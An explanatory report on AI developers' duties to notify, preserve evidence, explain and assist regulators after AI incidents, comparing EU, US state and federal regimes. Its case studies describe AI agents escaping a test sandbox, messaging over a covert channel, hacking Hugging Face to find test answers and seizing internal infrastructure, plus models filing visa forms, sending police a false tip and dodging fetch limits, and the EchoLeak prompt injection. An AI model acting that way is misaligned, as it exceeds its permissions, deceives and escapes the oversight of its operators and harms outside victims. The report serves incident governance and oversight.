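# Duties of AI developers to inform, explain and assist regulators after an incident

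## What happens after an AI incident, and who owes information to whom

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. Afterwards, a public authority usually wants to know what happened, whether it is still going on, why the system did it and what will prevent a repeat. The developer, the organisation that trained the model (EU law calls it the provider), has most of this information. Several laws therefore oblige developers to report certain incidents, and some let a regulator demand more than a report. These rules are new, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted such reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

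Each law covers its own narrower class of events. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident". US federal guidance of October 2026 introduced the "control incident", in which an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can count even if it harms no outsider. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic in which a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The federal guidance separately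 defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

### Notice, records, explanation and technical assistance

A developer may owe a regulator four different things after an incident, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Notice is a message that something happened, with a date and a rough description. A developer can give it within hours, before anyone understands the event. US state law mostly requires only notice. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that existing reporting laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

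Records are the evidence of what happened in an incident, and the most important are usually transcripts. A transcript preserves one full run of a model, including its instructions, written reasoning, outputs and tool use. A regulator with the necessary legal power can obtain records through a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers.

Unlike a chronology, an explanation has to identify what caused the system to act as it did. The records show that the agent entered another company's system on 11 July, but engineers reading the same records can disagree about whether it did so because of its training, its instructions or a badly built test.

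Technical assistance is the work a developer does, beyond handing over evidence, to help officials read, test or understand it. This might include providing tools to search a very large set of transcripts. It might also include a replay, in which someone runs the model again in a reconstruction of the incident, often with one condition changed, to see whether a suspected cause mattered.

The duties to give notice, provide records, explain and assist build on one another in that order. A regulator that has received no notice does not know which records to ask for, and the developer may have deleted them by the time the regulator learns of the event from a newspaper. Without records, the regulator cannot check the developer's explanation. Assistance depends on an explanation because a replay tests a proposed cause. The steps overlap in practice, since officials may need help to open the files,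 and a replay may overturn the first explanation. But a law that requires only notice leaves officials with no means of getting their questions answered. Arnold and Llerena want investigative powers because authorities often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models. After OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over, a Commission spokesman said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures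 the company intends to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers to follow up as graduated, beginning with requests for documents and information.

Hoefer reports that the US federal guidance calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. The guidance is entirely voluntary, but it covers more of the chain than any of the three state laws.

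### Duties that resemble these but differ

Developers must also disclose some information whether or not an incident has occurred. SB 53 requires them to publish transparency reports, and O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the state also receives a summary of the risks of using models inside the company, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These documents record what the developer expected, which is useful to an investigator later, but they don't describe what happened in an incident.

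Other notices go to people who need to protect themselves or their money. Merken and Scarcella (2026) list the American requirements in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. A developer can owe one of these notices but owe nothing to an AI regulator, or the reverse. For example, if an agent escapes its test environment but touches no personal data, these older rules may not apply.

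The word "explanation" can be confusing because it also refers to an individual's right. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by certain AI-assisted decisions, such as a loan refusal, can ask the deployer (the organisation using the AI system in its own work or service) for the main elements of the decision and the part the system played in it. That explanation concerns one decision about one person, whereas an incident explanation goes to a public authority and concerns the model's behaviour, including whether other copies of it would behave the same way.

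Incident reports do not all go to the same authority. DLA Piper (2025) describes a separate EU duty, in Article 73, for providers of AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Reports about the general-purpose models underlying those systems go to the AI Office.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. The agents being tested ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the open internet.

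The isolation failed. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that got around the controls, exchanged messages through a channel not intended for that purpose, and searched online for the answers to their test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had directed them to do any of this.

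Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and stated that the company had reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, but the staff who investigated had no sign yet of a link to the Hugging Face intrusion. They found one on 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

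Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that, according to European Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, had informed them before going public. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so it must have notified the Commission within about a day of making the connection, unless it had reported part of the affair earlier. The AI Office could not compel anything until its enforcement powers began on 2 August. In California, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

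In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later it added that this was an internal prototype, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying. OpenAI did not explain the causes until *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which appeared with the technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first notice. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations to which OpenAI had given limited access, published their own findings the same day.

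The August documents also put the start of the incident about two months earlier. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal infrastructure. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again. The notice of 21 July included none of this, so an official who had only that notice would have had no particular reason to ask about May.

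### What the developer can see and others cannot

Hugging Face was about as well equipped to investigate the attack as a victim can be, but it could not tell which model was behind the agents. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and turned to AI models to analyse them. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure. It used that model to reconstruct a timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Its notice suggested that the agents ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model without any, and both possibilities were wrong. The investigation did find the network name of an OpenAI machine, but it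 took OpenAI's own findings to establish what that meant. Nothing in Hugging Face's logs could have shown that the attack came from a test that had escaped containment.

OpenAI held the missing information. The transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning, which showed that they aimed to cheat on a test. One of the two models existed only inside the company, so no outsider could have rerun it to see how it behaved. OpenAI used training records to trace a rise in similar rule-breaking during an earlier training run. The test settings showed which safeguards were off, and the test's history showed that it included tasks that every OpenAI model tested on them had failed. A regulator needs all of this information to judge whether it is dealing with a badly secured laboratory, a badly trained model or both.

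A deployer typically has more information about an incident than the victim but less than the developer. It has its own instructions to the model, the outputs it received and the logs of any tools it connected, but not the training records or other customers' transcripts. If it rents access to the model, the developer may replace the version involved before anyone can examine it. In the Hugging Face case there was no separate deployer. OpenAI had trained the models, set the test and run it, so one organisation held nearly the whole record of its own failure.

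Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions while the company was still investigating. That month, Arnold and Llerena asked for more information, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI could have begun answering the last question from its own files that same week, but it gave the public the answer in August, and did so voluntarily.

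### The reporting regimes in December 2026

Mandatory reporting has so far done little to bring such events into the open, partly because there are few binding rules and their definitions are narrow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, found that the public had learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judged at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the definition the three states share. Lawyers also disagree about what the EU's definition covers. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but doubt that future ones will be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether even the Hugging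 Face incident was reportable.

Enforcement has started only in Europe, and only recently. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. In Washington, a White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. No federal statute clearly supports this requirement, so the table counts the US federal regime as voluntary.

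| Regime | Who must report | To whom | Binding and in force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (those "with systemic risk") | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
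| New York: RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | Binding, but takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | Binding, but takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US federal: guidance of October 2026 | Nobody under a general duty; developers may share incidents and near misses | National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | No; voluntary |
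| China | Providers of general-purpose AI | State authorities | Binding; China had adopted its mandate by July 2025 |

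## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Before reporting an event, a developer must decide whether the law covers its model, whether the event produced a listed kind of harm or behaviour, whether the law exempts the stage at which it happened, and whether the developer knows enough for the duty to begin. Most of the debate in 2026 has been about which harms count and which stages are exempt. Under the American state laws, an incident usually becomes reportable only after someone has died or been injured. The EU's list of harms is longer, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers unreleased models.

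### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
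- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of serious incidents does not include escape, deception or hacking, so an agent that breaks out of its test without damaging anything has not caused one. However, an agent that reads strangers' private files may well have, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law and the item on fundamental rights, unlike the other three, does not require the result to be serious.

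Article 55 applies this definition to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 73 applies the definition to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in machinery.

The 2026 amendments postponed Article 73 in practice, but not Article 55. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and set later dates for the high-risk obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives these dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so on the most natural reading nobody has to comply with it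 before 2 December 2027. The amendments also change who will receive some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office gains exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and will receive serious incident reports as part of that role.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered draft definitions and practical examples for Article 73, with comments open until 7 November 2025. At that time, the rules were still due to apply from August 2026. Anyone using the draft should check whether a final version has replaced it. The draft covers high-risk systems, so it can help only by analogy when an incident involves a general-purpose model.

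### The definition that three US states share

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that had cleared one chamber, sets it out in full. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law has substantially the same core requirements as the other two. A report is due if any of the following happens:

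- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

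A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

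Only the deception test can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it is hard to satisfy. If a model disables a monitor during a test designed to tempt it to do so, the incident falls outside the definition. If it does so during an ordinary coding task, the developer must still decide whether the model used deception or merely found the monitor unprotected, and whether the incident shows a greater risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties. Engineers could disagree in good faith about both questions.

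Incidents involving internal use of a model can be reportable under the state laws. The Illinois reporting form must have a field for whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, which would be pointless if the law covered only released products. A developer's duty to report under the Illinois law begins when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain.

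### The federal definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, defines a control incident by the agent's conduct rather than by the damage. A control incident consists of significant actions that the agent was not instructed to take and that compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, whether or not any outsider is affected.

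An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the action as instructed, and the hidden commands rather than the agent's own conduct as its main cause. So a bank whose agent sends money to a thief after reading an email containing hidden commands has a cybersecurity incident but probably not a control incident. The bank has a control incident if the agent makes an unauthorised payment without anyone's prompting, even if no one has breached its systems.

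An event need only pose a "reasonably foreseeable" or imminent risk of a control incident to count as a near miss. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and for now advise each organisation to set its own indicators and scores. Two developers could therefore both follow the guidance and still classify the same event differently.

Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules. A developer that opts for the federal standard then breaks Illinois law if it fails to meet that standard. The state can designate a guidance document as the standard, but the document must also require independent audits. The October guidance is voluntary and does not require audits, so it does not appear to qualify.

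### Two incidents under every test

The visa case is useful because the model crossed a clear line with almost no consequences. A State Department official said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through a publicly available form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of the applications, and the model did not compromise any of the department's systems. Anthropic found the submissions in late September and told the department on 8 October.

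The table compares that case with the Hugging Face incident.

| Test | Hugging Face incident | 20 visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed. It depends on whether access to internal data and private code infringed rights obligations or seriously harmed property, and on whether the Act covers models under internal test | No. None of the four listed results followed |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. The agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market | No, for the same reason |
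| States: access to weights | No. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury | No. Nobody touched the weights |
| States: catastrophic risk | No. The known harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No. There was no harm of that kind |
| States: loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury | No. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
| States: deception | Probably not. Getting around a control is not necessarily deceiving the developer | No. There is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic |
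| Federal: control incident | Yes. Nobody instructed the agents to leave the test or attack a company | Probably. It depends on whether the submissions were "significant" |
| Federal: near miss | Unnecessary for the July attack, but relevant to the earlier warnings | The fallback if the submissions were not "significant" |

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so applying them to either case is hypothetical. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California officials put the Hugging Face incident below SB 53's threshold. That is probably right on the statutory text, though the deception test leaves room for argument. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and used a message channel in a way OpenAI had not intended. The exemption for evaluations would not clearly have applied, because ExploitGym was meant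 to elicit hacking, not the subversion of OpenAI's own controls. An autonomous intrusion into a real company is also reasonable evidence of increased catastrophic risk, since the definition of that risk includes both cyberattacks and evasion of control. The case for reporting is weakest on deception, because a regulator would have needed the transcripts to show that the agents had misled OpenAI and not merely evaded its controls.

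In the visa case, a model that fills in an application form does not fall under migration in the EU's list of high-risk fields, though it could easily be mistaken for a system that does. The migration category covers systems that public authorities use to deal with migrants and their applications.

A second Anthropic case shows why the word "implicit" matters in the federal definition. In a July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved homicide and sent a made-up tip through the police department's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The model broke no explicit rule about forms,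 but any sensible operator would have expected it not to lie to the police. If the definition covered only written rules, whether the incident met it would have depended on a gap in Anthropic's own instructions.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. That ranking is fair by harm, but the White House reacted more sharply to the forms than it had to the break-ins. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a statement that called immediate disclosure of incidents "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading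 laboratories, but Curi and colleagues note that it left penalties unclear. It also does not define an incident, so read literally it would cover a chatbot's wrong answer, which makes it the widest reporting trigger in American policy and the hardest to apply.

### The RubyGems dispute

The EU's threshold led to a public disagreement in September. Independent security researchers reported that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw.

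A Commission spokesman then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, though it acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the company had notified the office of the Hugging Face incident, the most serious one known. The article also says that OpenAI had not reported the takeover of a German-language website, but The Next Web reported that it had.

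On OpenAI's version of the facts, no report was due for RubyGems, because retrieving public information does not kill anyone, disrupt infrastructure or damage property. A report might not have been due on the researchers' version either, because an unsuccessful attempt at exploitation might produce none of the listed results. Such an attempt would, however, be a control incident or at least a near miss under the federal definitions. OpenAI holds the transcripts that could show what the agents attempted. As long as the duty to report depends on a result that only the developer can establish, the AI Office has to rely on the developer to find the facts that would trigger the developer's own duty.

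### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes an internal test?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but that did not settle whether the law required it to, since a cautious company may report an event without accepting that it must.

The case against coverage rests mainly on two provisions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63) excludes models in research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until they are released. On this reading, Article 55 did not apply to the more capable of OpenAI's two models, which OpenAI never intended to release. A further argument is that Article 3(49) defines an incident of an AI *system*, whereas Article 55 governs *models*. If a court applied this distinction strictly, the reporting duty in Article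 55 would lose much of its content.

One argument that the Act covers the incident is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the conditions were real once the agents were breaking into a real company. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

Recital 115 is better evidence that the duty begins before release. It calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began at release. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot create a duty by itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release. If the unreleased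 research model came from the same run as a model already on the EU market, OpenAI would struggle to call it a separate prototype. The duty is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, if it was already on the EU market in July.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with Article 55, supports a broad reading of harm. Its reporting commitments list the outcomes in Article 3(49) as well as serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

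The argument that the reporting duty covers an escape is therefore fairly good when the escaped model is closely related to a released one, but weak when it is a true prototype. This is compatible with Bastians and Herbosch's view that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The result is strange for a safety law, because a developer may have no duty to report the escape of its most capable and least tested model.

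### Whether to wait for harm

Anyone drafting a reporting duty must mainly decide whether to require reports only of harm that has happened or to include near misses and purely internal events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes both in its working definition of an incident, and its list of uses for reports helps explain why. One use, estimating risks for insurance, requires data on actual losses. But a failure that caused no damage can be just as informative for two other uses on the list, surfacing novel risks and evaluating safety measures.

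The Hugging Face chronology is a practical argument for including near misses. OpenAI's staff had three internal warnings between late May and 5 July, none of which involved an injury or, so far as OpenAI knew, an outsider. But each event fits the federal definition of a control incident or a near miss, and a binding duty to report such events would have given an official some reason to ask questions before the attack began on 11 July. It is less certain that this would have prevented the attack, because the on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, and staff will not report a warning they do not recognise.

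GovAI recommends that the state and EU regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that the limited, voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, and that under present rules regulators and other developers might never learn of the next such failure. For the EU, expressly covering internal use is more urgent, because the Act's exclusions make it doubtful that such use is covered. In the American states, including near misses would matter more, because their laws already cover internal use but exclude most escapes by requiring an injury.

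OpenAI's proposal is narrower. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal would limit these incidents to behaviour that "could" get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The word "could" widens the definition to include attempts and some near misses. The Hugging Face incident would qualify, and the RubyGems incident might if the researchers are right. The visa applications and the police tip would not, because the model used public forms and took no secrets. Agents taking over their developer's own infrastructure, as OpenAI's did on 5 July, would not qualify either unless they also threatened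 an outsider.

OpenAI has an interest in how California draws this line. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, as saying that large companies may be able to absorb the costs of monitoring and security more easily than their competitors. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards are expensive and delay its research. The objection about cost applies more to the monitoring and security requirements than to reporting, which costs little once a developer has detected an event.

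Legislators have considered a wider trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a reportable incident if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar test in the first version of the RAISE Act. New York then aligned its bill with California's narrower law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, now thinks Newsom should have accepted the original. The wider wording would have given officials a stronger basis for demanding a report on Hugging Face, although "demonstrably increased" is also open to dispute.

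Critics can object that a wide trigger would lead to over-reporting. Anthropic's October report describes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. The models defeated a control without being instructed to, so without the word "significant" every instance would be a control incident. A company running many agents could produce such events continually. A small state office that received them all might overlook the one that mattered, and the developer could later point out that it had reported everything.

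The other objection is vagueness, which is a stronger objection to a binding law than to voluntary guidance. "Significant", "implicit" and "reasonably foreseeable" are workable terms when nobody faces a penalty. But Illinois can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report, so such a developer needs to know what the terms mean. The harm-based laws are also unclear. The RubyGems dispute arose under the EU's term "serious", and SB 53's deception test requires a judgement about catastrophic risk that few people could confidently make in the days after an event.

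Industry has suggested that regulators can learn about lesser events informally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) separates formal incident reporting from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or preliminary test results on mutually agreed terms. Such briefings are useful, but they are a weak substitute for near-miss reporting because the developer chooses what to mention. In the RubyGems case, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI, but the incident became public only because of outside researchers.

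Much of the over-reporting problem would disappear if the law treated events that reach outsiders differently from those that do not. It could require a prompt individual report whenever an agent, without authorisation, accesses or acts on a system outside the developer's control, whatever the damage. This test depends on what the agent did, so it requires no predictions about catastrophe. It would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the visa applications and the false police tip, and it would have obliged OpenAI to establish what its agents did at RubyGems. Purely internal control incidents and near misses could go into a periodic summary, with an individual report only if the agents had disabled monitoring, gained forbidden internet access or taken over infrastructure. Under this rule, OpenAI's discovery in late May would have needed an individual report, while Anthropic's link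 shorteners would have needed only a line in the next summary. California and Illinois already require large developers to send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, so incident summaries could use the same channel.

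## Preserving the evidence

A developer may need days or weeks to decide whether it must report an event, and it can lose evidence in the meantime because most companies delete logs automatically. The usual remedy is a hold, an instruction to stop deleting or changing anything that might be relevant. The hold should start when staff first suspect an incident, before they have worked out which laws apply, because they can't recover deleted transcripts and can lift the hold later if it proves unnecessary.

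### What to freeze

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | What did the agent see, what reasoning did it write down, and what did it do? |
| Tool and network logs | Which actions took effect, and which outside systems did the agent reach? |
| Exact model version, with its weights and settings | Which model acted, and can anyone run it again? |
| System instructions (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | What had the operator requested, allowed and forbidden? |
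| Test settings and a copy of the test environment | Which safeguards were off, and what could the agent get at? |
| Monitoring alerts, including dismissed ones | When could the developer have known? |
| Staff messages | What did people understand at the time? |
| Records of decisions | Who let the run continue or resume, and why? |

Engineers can easily overlook records of alerts, messages and decisions because these concern the staff rather than the model. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts could show why the agents left their test, but only the June alert and the staff's response to it showed that OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop them.

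Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, choose their evidence by working backwards from possible causes, which they sort into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its system instructions and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden commands.
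- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled its task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan incorrectly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Most of these items help with only one group of causes. Investigators might find a contextual factor in a user's prompt, or a system factor in a log of changes to the model. Transcripts are the most valuable item because they record the agent's written reasoning and actions, which are relevant to all three groups. However, the written reasoning may not match what produced the behaviour. If a developer keeps the transcripts but loses the change log, investigators can see what the agent did but may be unable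 to tell whether a recent update introduced the fault.

The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The public advisories described the attack but not why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or identified the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures may need different fixes, and an investigator trying to tell them apart would want the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's written reasoning.

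Ezell and colleagues would put only the less sensitive material in the incident report, including redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. That includes the complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance). The list covers the agent thoroughly but omits staff messages and decisions, so following it alone would not have preserved the evidence of how OpenAI handled its June alert.

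### How the evidence disappears

Developers update their models often, so a customer who requests a model by its general name may get a newer version a week later. The name alone therefore doesn't identify the version involved in an incident. The developer has to record the exact version and keep a copy of its weights.

Running the model again cannot reliably recreate a lost transcript. A language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from a weighted set of options, so the same instructions can lead to a break-in on one run and nothing unusual on the next. NIST, NSA and CISA cite this variability as one reason control incidents need more than standard cybersecurity practice. Saving the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) helps, but small differences in hardware or software can still change the result.

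Developers often delete customer logs quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a vendor's blog post, also gives 30 days as the default for OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. Both developers offer some customers zero retention. The deployer may then have the only copy, so it needs to record what its software sends to the model and which tool calls come back.

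Test environments can be even shorter-lived. The federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, to prevent unauthorised coordination between agents. This is good security because any messages or tools an agent leaves behind are deleted with the machine. But they may also be evidence, so before deleting the machine, the developer should export the logs and, after any alert, copy the disk.

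Sometimes there is no log to preserve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking dangerous requests on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic would have had to search the raw transcripts to find a dangerous exchange later, so a rule that required developers to preserve only alerts would have preserved no record of these exchanges.

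An agent with enough access could also alter the logs. OpenAI's agents had taken over a piece of internal infrastructure by 5 July, so this is plausible. The developer should send logs to storage that the agent cannot write to.

### Tracing an action to an agent

Attribution means linking an action in the outside world to the agent that took it, and so to a model, a run and a responsible company. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July attack from its own logs but could not attribute it. GovAI recommends that reporting laws require more reliable attribution.

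The developer could give every run an identifier and record which model version, test and staff member it belonged to. It could also send all the agents' outside traffic through a monitored gateway, which the federal guidance already recommends, and log which run made each connection. If a victim reported a network address and a time, the developer could then find the transcript of the run responsible, provided it had kept the gateway log for as long as the transcripts.

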